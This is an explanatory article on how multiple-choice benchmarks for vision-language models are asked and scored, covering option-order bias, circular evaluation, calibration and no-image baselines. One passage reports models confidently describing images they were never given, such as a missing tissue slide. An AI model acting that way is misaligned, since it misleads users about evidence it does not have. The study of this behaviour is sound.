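# Multiple-choice tests of vision-language models: option order, shortcuts in the option list, and asking about each option separately

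## How a multiple-choice visual question is asked and scored

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Researchers mostly test such models with multiple-choice questions. The model receives an image, a question and a short list of possible answers, and picks one. A program then counts how often the model's picks match an answer key. Published collections of such questions are called benchmarks. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested each of 19 models on 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. The field widely uses these benchmarks to compare released models.

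A multiple-choice score measures only whether the model returned the letter on the answer key. People usually treat a high score as evidence that the model saw what the image contains and understood the question. Often that is true, but a model can also reach the correct letter in other ways.

### What the model receives

Most VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, and the projector converts those vectors into the form in which the language model takes in words. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so researchers call the converted vectors visual tokens. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Loop to Look Better*, write the whole path in two steps:

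$$V = P(E(I)), \qquad Y \sim D(Y \mid x, V)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $E$ the encoder, $P$ the projector and $V$ the visual tokens. The language model $D$ then produces the answer $Y$ from the text $x$ and the visual tokens. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, turns an image of 300,000 pixels into about 383 visual tokens. In this standard design the encoder runs once, without access to the question, and its output stays fixed while the language model writes. If the encoder loses a detail, the language model cannot use it to answer the question, but it will normally still pick an option.

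One item will serve as the example from here on. It goes back to a video benchmark: Cai, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *TemporalBench*, give a caption about a person slicing ginger with a knife in the left hand, and show how to make it false by changing three slices to two. Here the item has a still image, in which a left hand holds a knife that has cut three slices of ginger. The text that goes to the model with the image looks like this:

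```
What does the image show?
A. three slices of ginger, knife in the left hand
B. two slices of ginger, left hand
C. three slices of ginger, right hand
D. three slices of carrot, left hand
Respond with only the letter of the correct option. Do not explain. Answer:
```

This is a full-list prompt, which shows the image, the question and all the options together and asks for one choice. Option A is the correct option, the one the answer key marks as right. The other three are distractors, or wrong options. The last line comes from the prompt that Saxena and colleagues used.

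Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored Flaws in Multiple-Choice VQA Evaluations*, divide such a prompt into the question, the instruction, the options, the option IDs (here the letters), the mark between an ID and its option, and the mark between options. The field has no standard for any of these. The usual instruction for V\*Bench, a benchmark of small visual details, is to select the correct answer, without specifying whether to reply with the letter or the option's wording. Rosenthal and colleagues replaced it with an instruction to reply with the letter alone, without brackets, colons or dots.

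The format is attractive mostly for practical reasons. Each item needs only one prompt, the reply can be a single token, and grading means comparing that token with the key. Nobody has to decide whether a free-form reply such as "a few bits of ginger root" is close enough to the right answer. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that unrestricted replies need more complicated grading methods, such as text-matching rules or a second language model that acts as judge.

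### Letter probabilities and generated text

An evaluator can get a one-letter answer from the model's probabilities or from the text it writes. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token that might come next. In letter scoring, the evaluator compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the point where the answer should begin and records the most probable letter. In text scoring, the model writes its reply and a program searches it for a letter. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, letter scoring is common for text-only language models but not for VLMs.

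The two readings can disagree about the same model and the same item. Suppose that after the ginger prompt, the model gives the next token a probability of 0.6 of being "The", 0.2 of being A and 0.1 of being B. Letter scoring records A. If the evaluator lets the model write a reply, the model might write "The person has cut two slices, so B", and text scoring records B. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes this failure, in which the reply opens with a word outside the set of letters. It also describes replies such as "A possible answer could be C", which open with a valid letter used only as an article.

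How much this matters depends on the model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, compared the two readings on four text-only models, using a prompt with an explicit instruction to answer with a single letter. The readings disagreed on 10.2% of questions for Mistral-7b and on 56.8% for Gemma-7b. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, changing only the reading raised Gemma-7b's score from 30.2% by letter probabilities to 50.8% by written answers.

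Those models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the two readings now seem to agree more often for VLMs in general. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) logged both readings for 536,781 vision-language answers and found that they agreed on 96.6% of them. Agreement can still be much lower in a particular set-up. In a medical VLM that *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (2026) examined, the letter score disagreed with the written answer on 906 of 1,500 questions (60.4%). The cause was a small mismatch in tokens. The scoring program measured the probability of a closing bracket followed by a separate letter token, but the model wrote the bracket and letter as one token.

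Letter probabilities are also a doubtful measure of a model's answer when the prompt asks it to reason first. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision--Language Models* (2026) points out that a letter's probability immediately after the prompt does not measure the answer the model gives after writing out its reasoning.

Text scoring has its own problems, because it needs a rule for finding the letter in the reply. The rule in *Not All Error Yields to Scale* gives priority to a letter in brackets or one that follows wording such as "the answer is". If the reply has neither, the rule picks the final free-standing letter that matches an option. Rosenthal and colleagues used a much stricter rule, under which "A." is wrong if the key has "A". They therefore also report coverage, the share of replies that consist of a permitted option ID. Saxena and colleagues passed the replies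 that their rules could not settle, 0.4% of the total, to another model.

Most evaluators count a reply with no recoverable letter as an error, so a low score may reflect the model's formatting rather than a visual failing. The share of such replies varies widely in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), which again covers text-only models. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, its extraction rule found no answer in 98.7% of the replies from one model with 1.7 billion parameters, but found one in every reply from the largest Gemma 3 model. A published score ought to come with the method used to read the answers and the share of unusable replies, so that readers can tell formatting problems from visual errors.

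### One option at a time, or no options

The same item can go to the model without the list. In a per-option yes/no test, the evaluator writes one separate prompt for each option and asks whether that option is right, with no other option in view. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, did this for questions about the classification of birds, turning each of four options into a statement. In their wording, the prompt for option A of the ginger item would be:

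```
The image shows exactly three slices of ginger and a knife in the left hand.
Is this statement correct? Please answer Yes or No.
```

Three more prompts follow, one for each distractor. *Binary Verification for Zero-Shot Vision* (Hu and Liu, 2025) uses a True/False version for map questions: "A is northwest of B. Answer: True or False." This method needs one call per option, while the full-list prompt needs one per item, but the calls can run in parallel.

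Rewriting an option as a standalone statement removes context that the full list provides. The statement needs the word "exactly" because a picture of three slices also contains two slices, so a model could reasonably accept "the image shows two slices of ginger". In the full list, the intended meaning is clear because "three slices" appears next to "two slices". The list format also implies that exactly one option is right. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which scored the same sets of three statements singly and together, stated in the joint prompt that exactly one statement had support. A model that judges each statement alone lacks this information and can answer yes to all four options.

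Yes/no replies, like letters, need a rule for reading the answer from the model's output. *RAMP* (2026) defines a readout by the prompt, the tokens that count as answers, the meaning of each token, and the rule for ties. The set of answer tokens is easy to get wrong because "True", "true" and "TRUE" are different tokens. The ImageEval system adds up their probabilities before comparing them with those for "False". How to combine four yes/no answers into one mark for the item is a separate decision, with large effects on the score.

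Cloze scoring is a related method that also presents each option separately. As *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes it, the evaluator appends each option to the question on its own and computes the probability the model assigns to that text. The model is not asked whether the option is right, so a fluent false option can score higher than an awkwardly worded true one.

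Finally, the evaluator can drop the options altogether and ask for a free answer, which the model writes without seeing any options. For questions of this kind Saxena and colleagues end the prompt as follows:

```
How many slices of what has the person cut, and which hand holds the knife?
Answer concisely with just the final value or term. Answer:
```

The question had to change because "What does the image show?" relies on the four options to indicate the sort of answer wanted. Without them, "somebody preparing food" is a true reply that matches nothing on the answer key. The narrower question fixes this but also reveals that someone has cut something with a knife.

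Grading is the harder part. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) asks for the answer without an explanation, and uses a text-only language model to judge any reply that its rules cannot settle. The judge receives the question, the correct answer, a list of accepted variants and the reply, but not the image, and returns "equivalent", "not equivalent" or "unsure". This loses some of the exactness that made multiple choice attractive, and the judge's errors affect the score.

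### What can produce a right answer

The chance level is the score to expect from random answers under a given format and scoring rule. For a full-list prompt with four options, it is 25%. A score means little until it is compared with this level. Tan and colleagues report that LLaVA-OV-7B, an open VLM, scored 27.5% on four-option questions about plant species, which is only slightly better than guessing. Models can also score below chance. In a rerun by Saxena and colleagues, one InternVL3.5 model scored 2.3% on 132 four-option questions from the BLINK benchmark. A result that far below chance suggests a systematic cause in the model or the test rather than a mere lack of knowledge.

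A model can answer correctly by luck or by using the image, the text of the question and options, or the layout of the list. A shortcut is a cue that leads to the correct option without the understanding that the item is meant to test. Most of the shortcuts that concern evaluators are in the text and layout, but the image can also provide one if a glance is enough to answer a question that seems to require a close look. Tan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on bird species, and it scored 65.5% with distractors chosen for their similarity to the photograph and 97.2% with distractors drawn at random. A rough impression is enough when the alternatives are very different birds, so the higher score is little evidence that the model can identify a species.

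The text raised concern first, because early visual question answering models, which were given no answer options, did surprisingly well from the question alone. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that in the leading dataset "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" without looking at the image scored 87%. A model trained on questions without images reached 48.2%, against 60.4% for the best model with images. The researchers then rebuilt the dataset so that most questions came with two similar images that had different answers, and the best model, without retraining, fell to 54.2%. Some bias remained, as *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019) notes that "2" was still the right answer to 27% of the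 "how many" questions in the new training set.

A multiple-choice item gives the model more text than those early questions did, because the options are also text, and a model can compare them with general knowledge or with one another. General knowledge does not always help. In the ginger item, it favours option C, a distractor, because most people hold a knife in the right hand. Withholding the image shows how well a model can answer from the text alone.

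Layout is the order of the options and the letters in front of them, regardless of what the options mean. A model that habitually answers A gets full marks on the ginger item, as printed above, without using the image or the words.

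## Testing whether option order and labels change the answer

An evaluator can easily expose a model's habit of answering A by reordering the options and asking again. If the model recognises what the picture shows, it should still choose the correct option after the move. Such a habit may come from position bias, a preference for a place in the list such as first or last, or from label bias, a preference for a particular letter or digit wherever it appears. Many researchers call both "selection bias". Checking for them takes more calls to the model but no new images or questions.

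### Shuffling, rotating and relabelling

It helps to first run the unchanged prompt twice. Many models pick each token partly at random, so some answers change between identical runs, and the evaluator needs to know how often this happens to judge any later changes. Options that refer to other options, such as "both A and B", need rewriting before the evaluator moves them.

The simplest check is to shuffle each item's options once and compare the new score with the old one. This shows whether the score depended on the benchmark's original option order. It is a weak test of any single item, because a random shuffle of four options leaves the correct one in place a quarter of the time.

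Rotation is more thorough. The evaluator moves every option down one place, brings the last one to the top, and repeats this until each option has stood in each slot once. The ginger item then gives four prompts, shown here with the options shortened:

| Rotation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **three slices, left hand** | two slices | right hand | carrot |
| 2 | carrot | **three slices, left hand** | two slices | right hand |
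| 3 | right hand | carrot | **three slices, left hand** | two slices |
| 4 | two slices | right hand | carrot | **three slices, left hand** |

Circular evaluation counts the item as right only if the model picks the correct option in all four rows. A model that always answers A is right in the first row and wrong in the other three, so it fails.

Rotation cannot separate position bias from label bias, because the first option is always called A. To separate them, the evaluator reverses the letters, so that the first option is D and the last is A. A model that favours the first position will then choose D too often, and one that favours the letter A will choose the last option too often. Replacing the letters with digits shows whether the bias depends on the labels being letters.

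For each of these checks, the evaluator should report the accuracy and the share of answers that flip. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) counts a flip whenever the model picks an option with different content. So a model that answers A in all four rows above has flipped, even though its letter never changed.

Accuracy alone may not show how many answers change when the options are shuffled. Suppose that after a shuffle, 10 answers in 100 go from right to wrong, 10 from wrong to right, and 10 from one wrong option to another. Accuracy is the same, but 30% of the answers have changed.

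### A worked example

Take a model that knows the answer to 40% of four-option items and answers A on the rest. If the answer key is balanced, A is correct on a quarter of the items it does not know, and it scores

$$0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.25 = 0.55$$

If A is correct on 40% of the items the model cannot answer, the score rises to $0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.40 = 0.64$, although the model cannot answer any more items than before. Circular evaluation lowers the score to 0.40, because answering A every time cannot be right in all four rotations.

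A second model, which knows the same 40% but guesses evenly among the four options on the rest, makes a useful comparison:

| Test | Answers A when it does not know | Guesses evenly when it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced key | 55% | 55% |
| A correct on 40% of unknown items | 64% | 55% |
| Circular evaluation | 40% | 40.2% |
| Every correct option moved to A | 100% | 55% |
| Every correct option moved to B | 40% | 55% |

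The 0.2 points come from items guessed correctly in every rotation. A random guesser gets all four rotations of a four-option item right with probability $(1/4)^4$, or one in 256, so the chance level of circular evaluation is about 0.4%, compared with 25% when each item is asked once. Under circular evaluation, the chance level is 25% for two-option items and one in 3,125 for five-option items.

Both models lose about 15 points under circular evaluation, although only one of them has a position or label bias. Part of a drop under circular evaluation comes from losing credit for correct guesses, so the drop alone does not prove that a model favours a slot. Moving every correct option to the same slot distinguishes the two models, as does counting how often each model picks each letter.

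### Models that lean heavily on one slot

Video-LLaVA, an open video model with 7 billion parameters, is the clearest case of a model favouring one option regardless of its content. In *Addressing Blind Guessing*, Loginova, Shekhar and colleagues (2024) tested it on four video benchmarks, labelling the options a0, a1, a2 and so on to avoid any bias toward particular letters. After one random shuffle of the options, it chose a1, the second slot, on 64% to 66% of the items in three benchmarks and 51% in the fourth, NExT-QA. An unbiased model would have chosen a1 on 20% to 33% of items, depending on the number of options. When all the options were left blank on STAR, a benchmark of everyday actions, Video-LLaVA chose a1 99% of the time.

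This barely showed in accuracy, which on STAR was 34.7% in the original order and 35.5% after the shuffle. Loginova and colleagues then put the correct option in the same slot for every question. Video-LLaVA scored 79.2% when that slot was a1 and 20.3% when it was a0, so at least 59% of its answers must have changed between the two arrangements. Many answers can therefore change with option order even when a shuffle barely changes accuracy.

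Video-LLaVA is an old model, and even at the time, not all models had this position bias. SeViLA, which was built for multiple-choice video questions, scored between 63.0% and 65.3% on NExT-QA wherever the correct option was placed.

Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether such habits grow when the questions get harder. They built 63,894 items from six collections of photographs of subjects such as birds, dogs, cars and aircraft. Each item asks which of four written descriptions matches the photograph, and the correct answer is spread evenly across the four letters. If the photograph shows a blackbird, the wrong options describe things like vehicles or food in an easy item, other birds in a medium item, and very similar blackbirds in a hard item.

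On easy items, the models chose each letter roughly equally often. On hard bird items without species names, LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose A nearly three times as often as A was correct. This was label bias, because it persisted even when A was listed last. The model favoured 1 in the same way when the labels were digits, so the bias was towards the first label in a series, not only the letter A. InternVL2.5-8B favoured A only slightly. Qwen2.5-VL-3B showed a mixture of label bias and position bias, and on hard items it chose D too often when D came first.

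It makes sense that a model falls back on a habit when it cannot tell the options apart. The change in accuracy, however, does not grow steadily with difficulty. These are the scores of two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on aircraft, with the aircraft's name included in each description:

| Difficulty | 3B, letters ABCD | 3B, letters DCBA | 7B, letters ABCD | 7B, letters DCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100.0% | 83.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
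| Medium | 98.0% | 43.1% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Hard | 65.7% | 37.7% | 71.1% | 71.4% |

The smaller model loses 16, 55 and 28 points. Its loss on hard items is smaller partly because its ordinary score was already closer to chance. For the same reason, accuracy is a poor way to detect bias in a weak model. LLaVA-v1.5-13B's accuracy fell only from 37.5% to 34.7% on the hard bird items, even though it heavily overused A on them.

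The 98.0% in the middle row is still misleading by itself, because anyone who saw only that figure would conclude that the 3B model recognises aircraft about as well as the 7B model. Some of the 3B model's collapse may come from the odd layout, in which D precedes A, rather than from any preference. A model that loses 16 points even when the distractors are not aircraft probably has trouble connecting an option with its letter, which is a real weakness but not a failure of vision.

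Circular evaluation also produces large drops in scores. In *Evaluating Visual and Cultural Interpretation*, Park, Baek and colleagues (2024) credit the method to an earlier benchmark, MMBench. They applied it to K-Viscuit, a set of 657 four-option questions about Korean culture, and the models they tested lost between 16.9% and 30.4% of their ordinary scores. Molmo-7B-D lost the most, and its ordinary score of 61.0% would fall to about 42%.

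Guessing could account for around two thirds of Molmo-7B-D's drop under circular evaluation, although Park and colleagues take such drops as a sign that models rely on positional cues. By the reasoning in the worked example, if the model knew some answers and guessed evenly on the rest, its ordinary score of 61.0% would mean that it knew about 48%. Circular evaluation would then give it about 48%, a relative loss of 21% without any position bias. The observed loss is larger, so option order probably does matter for this model.

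### Newer models and small effects

Some later studies found much smaller effects. *VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,548 Vietnamese exam, driving and IQ questions that depend on diagrams, charts or traffic scenes. Shuffling the options lowered accuracy by 0.33 points and did not change the models' ranking.

In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, a wider study of six video benchmarks, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) ran similar checks on Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model from July 2026. Neither shuffling the options nor replacing letters with digits changed its score on any benchmark by more than 1.3 points. On NExT-QA, for example, it scored 86.7% in the original order, 87.1% after shuffling and 87.0% with digits.

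These figures rule out a bias toward one slot as strong as Video-LLaVA's, since a model that gets 87% of five-option items right after a shuffle cannot be choosing the same slot most of the time. They give only a wide range for the share of answers that flipped. An answer can flip only if it is wrong in at least one of the two orders. On NExT-QA, 13.3% of the answers were wrong before the shuffle and 12.9% after it, so anywhere from 0.4% to 26.2% could have flipped.

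The lower part of that range seems more likely. Across 41 text-only models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that the more accurate a model was on a benchmark, the fewer of its answers flipped, with a rank correlation of -0.95. Flips were concentrated on items where the model gave its top two options similar probabilities. A strong model has fewer such items, but it will still have some on a difficult benchmark. An evaluator who has already done the shuffled run can count the flips without running the model again, and has little excuse for publishing the accuracy alone.

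### Neutral changes of format

Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, varied three details of the prompt that have no bearing on the question: four sets of labels (capital letters, small letters, digits and Roman numerals), four ways of marking off the label ("A:", "A.", "A)" and "(A)"), and three ways of separating the options (a line break, a comma or a semicolon). Together these make 48 formats. They ran seven models on five datasets in every format, with random sampling switched off. They also used circular evaluation throughout, so option order could not explain the differences between formats.

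The rankings still changed often. The most extreme case was LLaVA-OV on A-OKVQA, a benchmark of general knowledge about images. It moved from second-lowest to first between two formats, and its accuracy differed by nearly 50 points. One format used lowercase letters in double brackets, with the options on separate lines, and the other used capital letters followed by dots, with commas between the options. No model kept a stable rank on A-OKVQA across the 48 formats. On MMBench and V\*Bench, the best model stayed first while the others changed places. Rankings were most stable on HRBench-4K, a benchmark of high-resolution images.

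One cause is how a model splits text into tokens. Some tokenisers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the token "A" never appears in the prompt, even though the model has to answer with it. Several models did worse in formats where this happened. Gemma-3, which keeps the letter as its own token in all the formats tested, had the smallest variation in accuracy. Rosenthal and colleagues also checked whether the models were simply failing to follow the instruction about how to reply, but this did not explain the results.

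Format can affect larger models' scores too. On V\*Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 72.7% and 81.7% depending on the format, and the 32B version scored between 78.9% and 81.5%. The 7B version scored higher than the 32B version in 7 of the 48 formats. GPT-5.2-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, ranged from 67.6% to 71.8%. That spread of about 4 points is larger than any in the Gemini 3.6 Flash test, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the gap between the best and worst of 48 formats will nearly always be larger than the gap between two.

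Most evaluators cannot run 48 formats with four rotations each. Testing every model on the same few formats would at least show whether a lead of two or three points remains when the punctuation changes. Giving each model the format its developers recommend without saying so does not help, because the formats may affect the scores more than the differences between the models do.

### Correcting for a preference, and why one bias score is not enough

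An evaluator can estimate how much a model favours each label and correct its answers for that preference, instead of averaging over many orders. This method, called calibration, requires the model's label probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues estimate the preference in two ways, from prompts without meaningful content and from a random 10% of the real items, and average the results into a vector $B$ with one number per letter. They then correct the model's raw scores for the four letters, $L$, before choosing the highest:

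$$L' = L - \alpha B$$

The factor $\alpha$ shrinks when the model is confident, so the correction mostly affects answers the model is unsure about. The method raised LLaVA-v1.5-13B from 45.0% to 66.3% on dog breeds of medium difficulty. For the stronger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the changes ranged from -0.7 to +1.8 points.

Loginova and colleagues estimate the preference from items that nobody could answer properly, because the video is black, the question is missing or the options are blank. They count any pattern that remains in the answers as bias. The weighted version of their method raised Video-LLaVA's score on STAR from about 34.8% to 37.5% and hardly changed SeViLA's. Treating all of that pattern as bias is risky, because a model may still choose sensibly from the question and options when the video is black.

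To judge such corrections, researchers often use a single bias score. One common score takes the share of answers that fall on each letter and computes the standard deviation of those shares. Ok and colleagues showed in October 2026 that this score mixes two different things. If every item appears in all its rotations, then

$$\text{bias score} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}$$

The flip rate is the share of items on which the model's choice changes in at least one rotation. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among those items only. It excludes items on which the model chooses the same option in all four rotations, because these add one answer to each letter, whether the option is right or wrong, and so can't make the shares uneven.

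Two models with the same bias score can perform very differently under circular evaluation. The model from the worked example has a flip rate of 0.60 and always answers A on the items that flip, which gives a skew of 0.433 and a bias score of 0.26. Another model might flip on 90% of items, answer A three quarters of the time on those items, and spread its other answers evenly over the remaining letters. Its skew would be 0.289 and its bias score also 0.26. Over all rotations, both models answer A 70% of the time. But the first scores 40% under circular evaluation, while the second cannot score more than 10%, because an item that flips cannot pass.

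Ok and colleagues compared two remedies. A calibration method called PriDe divides each letter's probability by an estimate of the model's general preference for that letter. The other method asks every item twice, in the given order and in reverse, then multiplies each option's two probabilities and picks the option with the largest product. Suppose "three slices" gets 0.5 at A in the given order and 0.3 at D in reverse, while "two slices" gets 0.3 at B and then 0.4 at C. The model's choice changes between the two orders, but the products are 0.15 and 0.12, so the evaluator records "three slices".

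| Average result | No correction | PriDe | Both orders multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap between best and worst slot for the correct option | 16.7 points | 9.6 points | 8.2 points |
| Pairs of models whose ranking depends on the rotation | 15.4% | 15.4% | 10.6% |
| Change in accuracy | – | +0.5 points | +2.8 points |
| Change in share of items with the same wrong option in every rotation | – | +0.3 points | +6.2 points |

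Both methods roughly halve the gap between slots. PriDe does so almost entirely by reducing the skew, and answers still flip about as often. Multiplying the two orders stops about a third of the flipping items from flipping, which also makes rankings steadier. But the stable answer to many of those items is a distractor (last row), so a lower flip rate does not mean that the model is right more often.

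All these measurements come from text-only models, and the sizes of the effects may differ for VLMs. The formula is arithmetic, so it holds for any model. An evaluator can compute the flip rate, the skew and the accuracy from a single set of rotations, and should publish all three.

### What rotation leaves in place

All of these checks change an option's position or label but not its wording, so any cue in the wording remains after shuffling, rotation or calibration. Gemini 3.6 Flash's scores barely changed when the options were reordered, and it also scored above chance on all six video benchmarks without the video.

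The ginger item has such a cue. In the full wording, its correct option is the longest and the only one that mentions the knife. A model that always picks the longest option would choose it in all four rotations and pass circular evaluation without using the image.

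## Measuring what can be answered without the image or without the question

Removing the image can expose shortcuts that rotating the options leaves in place. If the model still scores well above chance, it is using something other than the image to reach the right answers. The evaluator can then withhold other parts of the item to find out what it is using.

### What each test withholds

All of these tests reuse the benchmark's own items and answer key.

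| Test | What the model receives | What can lift the score above chance |
|---|---|---|
| No image | Question and options | General knowledge, memorised items, cues in the question or options |
| Blank image | Question, options and an empty picture | The same, with the prompt in its usual form |
| Options only | Options | Cues within the list, memorised lists |
| No question | Image and options | A closer match between the picture and the correct option than between the picture and the distractors |
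| Fixed rule | Nothing, because a simple program picks the option | Regularities in the wording |

The ginger item's question, "What does the image show?", contains no information about the picture. Its blind test is therefore almost the same as its options-only test, and its no-question test is almost the same as the full test. The tests give different results when the question contains information, as in "Which hand is holding the knife?"

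A blank image keeps the prompt in the form the model is used to, but the model may detect that the picture is empty. Some researchers therefore also substitute a real picture from another item. *Beyond Accuracy*, by Zafar, Murali and Vashist, compares real, blank and shuffled images on four medical benchmarks. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gives a reason to test with both blank and substituted images. Its training method cut the rate at which models described evidence they did not have from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. The trained models no longer did this with blank images, and the remaining failures came from real scans of the right kind that belonged to another question.

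A wrong picture is less suitable for measuring a blind score because it can support a distractor. If the ginger item came with a photograph of two slices, a model that read the photograph correctly would choose option B and be marked wrong.

A blind score can be too low because the scoring program fails to read the answers correctly. Piercy and colleagues ran QBench-Video, a benchmark about video quality, without the videos. The benchmark's own scoring program gave the model 17.3%, far below the chance level of 37.3%. A more lenient program gave the same replies 50.8%. Most of the replies were a letter in brackets, which the official program did not accept. An evaluator who relied on the official score would have wrongly concluded that the model could not guess the answers without the videos.

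Refusals also lower a model's blind score. A model that replies that it cannot see any image has responded appropriately, but it gets no mark for the item, even if the text gives the answer away. The evaluator should therefore report the share of refusals next to the score.

### How much of a score survives without the image

A blind score of 40% means one thing when chance is 20% and another when chance is 37%. To compare benchmarks, subtract chance from both the blind score and the full score:

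$$\text{surviving share} = \frac{\text{blind} - \text{chance}}{\text{full} - \text{chance}}$$

EgoSchema, a benchmark of long first-person videos, has five options per item, so chance is 20%. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 80.6% with the videos and 47.6% without them:

$$\frac{47.6 - 20}{80.6 - 20} = \frac{27.6}{60.6} \approx 0.455$$

About 45% of the model's advantage over guessing is still there when it has no video.

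Piercy and colleagues ran the blind test on all six of their video benchmarks. The last two columns here follow from their scores:

| Benchmark | Chance | Best fixed rule | No video | Full | No video ÷ full | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 23.0% | 40.3% | 86.7% | 46.5% | 30.4% |
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 29.7% | 47.6% | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.5% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 29.2% | 40.4% | 84.1% | 48.0% | 26.1% |
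| QBench-Video | 37.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 74.7% | 66.1% | 32.4% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 35.7% | 37.8% | 82.6% | 45.8% | 12.2% |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 68.2% | 39.1% | 25.1% |

Without the video, the model keeps on average 51% of its raw accuracy but only 29% of its accuracy above chance. The raw figure overstates how much the model can answer without the video, most of all where chance accuracy is high. On QBench-Video, for example, random guessing would still get half of the full score.

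The same correction for chance applies to a widely noticed result from March 2026. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) divided accuracy without the images by accuracy with them, without subtracting chance from either. Across four leading models and six benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of 1,042 items correctly without the images (43.8%) and scored 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its raw accuracy. Subtracting 20 points for chance from both scores lowers that share to 57%, which is still a lot.

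The surviving share depends on both the model and the benchmark. If a new model uses images better but guesses no better without them, its share falls, although the items are as easy to guess as before. The share is also unstable for weak models. With chance at 25%, a blind score of 26% and a full score of 27% give a share of 50%, but both margins over chance could be noise. The chance, blind and full scores are best published along with the share.

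Scores with black videos were within 2.8 points of the no-video scores on five benchmarks, and 4.1 points higher on QBench-Video. Despite its name, the study's "No question" condition hid the options as well as the question and asked for a letter. It therefore measured only the model's preference for certain letters, not whether the model could match the options to the video. The scores in this condition were close to chance.

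The fixed rules use no model. Piercy and colleagues wrote five of them, based on how long the options are, how similar they are to one another and which words they share with the question. They chose the best rule for each benchmark after seeing the scores, and it scored 2.9 to 9.7 points above chance. Choosing the rule this way inflates the result on small benchmarks. On the 454 Perception Test items, the best of five useless rules would beat chance by about two points through luck alone, so the 4.1-point margin there is not very impressive. The 9.7-point margin on EgoSchema is too large to explain this way.

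Gemini's blind scores averaged 10.8 points higher than the rules' scores. The model must therefore be getting something from the text that these simple rules miss, such as knowledge of what people usually do in a kitchen.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

The wording of the prompt affects a model's score when the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without images, using two prompts. In the first, they kept the usual instruction to answer from the image provided. In the second, they added that the image had been removed, and asked for a best guess and a reason. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did better with the first prompt in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

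Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model behaving as if it had a picture uses patterns in the benchmark that it does not use when explicitly guessing. They inferred this from the scores, without examining the model's internal workings. The explanation could be simpler, since the added instruction also asked for a reason and may have made the model more cautious. They made the comparison with only one model.

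Benchmark makers often look for guessable items by telling a model to guess, but this can miss some of them. Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026), in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, therefore did not mention the missing image in their blind tests. Running both prompts takes little effort, and the higher score is the better estimate of how well the items can be answered from the text alone.

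Reading a model's explanations does little to show whether it used the image. Asadi and colleagues asked a range of models from 2025 200 questions about non-existent images, and on average the models described the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both in convincing detail.

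### What the text gives away in medical questions

Medical items often contain a lot of text because the question may include the patient's history. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much each part of the item contributes. They used 7,706 questions from six medical collections and averaged the results over 13 configurations of open models. Chance accuracy was 22.1%.

| The model receives | Accuracy | Share of above-chance accuracy |
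|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% | 100% |
| Question and options | 53.96% | 79% |
| Image and options | 43.84% | 54% |
| Options only | 29.71% | 19% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a model can often reach the same answer from either the text or the image.

Shortcuts don't account for all of the 79%, because a doctor should use the history too, and symptoms alone are sometimes enough for a diagnosis. But a score of 62.63% is poor evidence that a model can read scans when it gets 53.96% without them. The image added 8.7 points on average. Among the commercial models that Wang and colleagues tested separately, it added 11.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 4.0 for the weaker and much smaller GPT-5.4-nano.

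The options-only score of 29.71% probably understates how much models can infer from the lists, because nobody had trained those models to use patterns in them. Wang and colleagues also trained a small model to choose answers without the question or the image, using only the options, the name of each item's source, and statistics such as the length of each option. It scored 38.1% on items it had not seen. On one collection, MedThinkVQA, where chance was 20%, it scored 57.8%.

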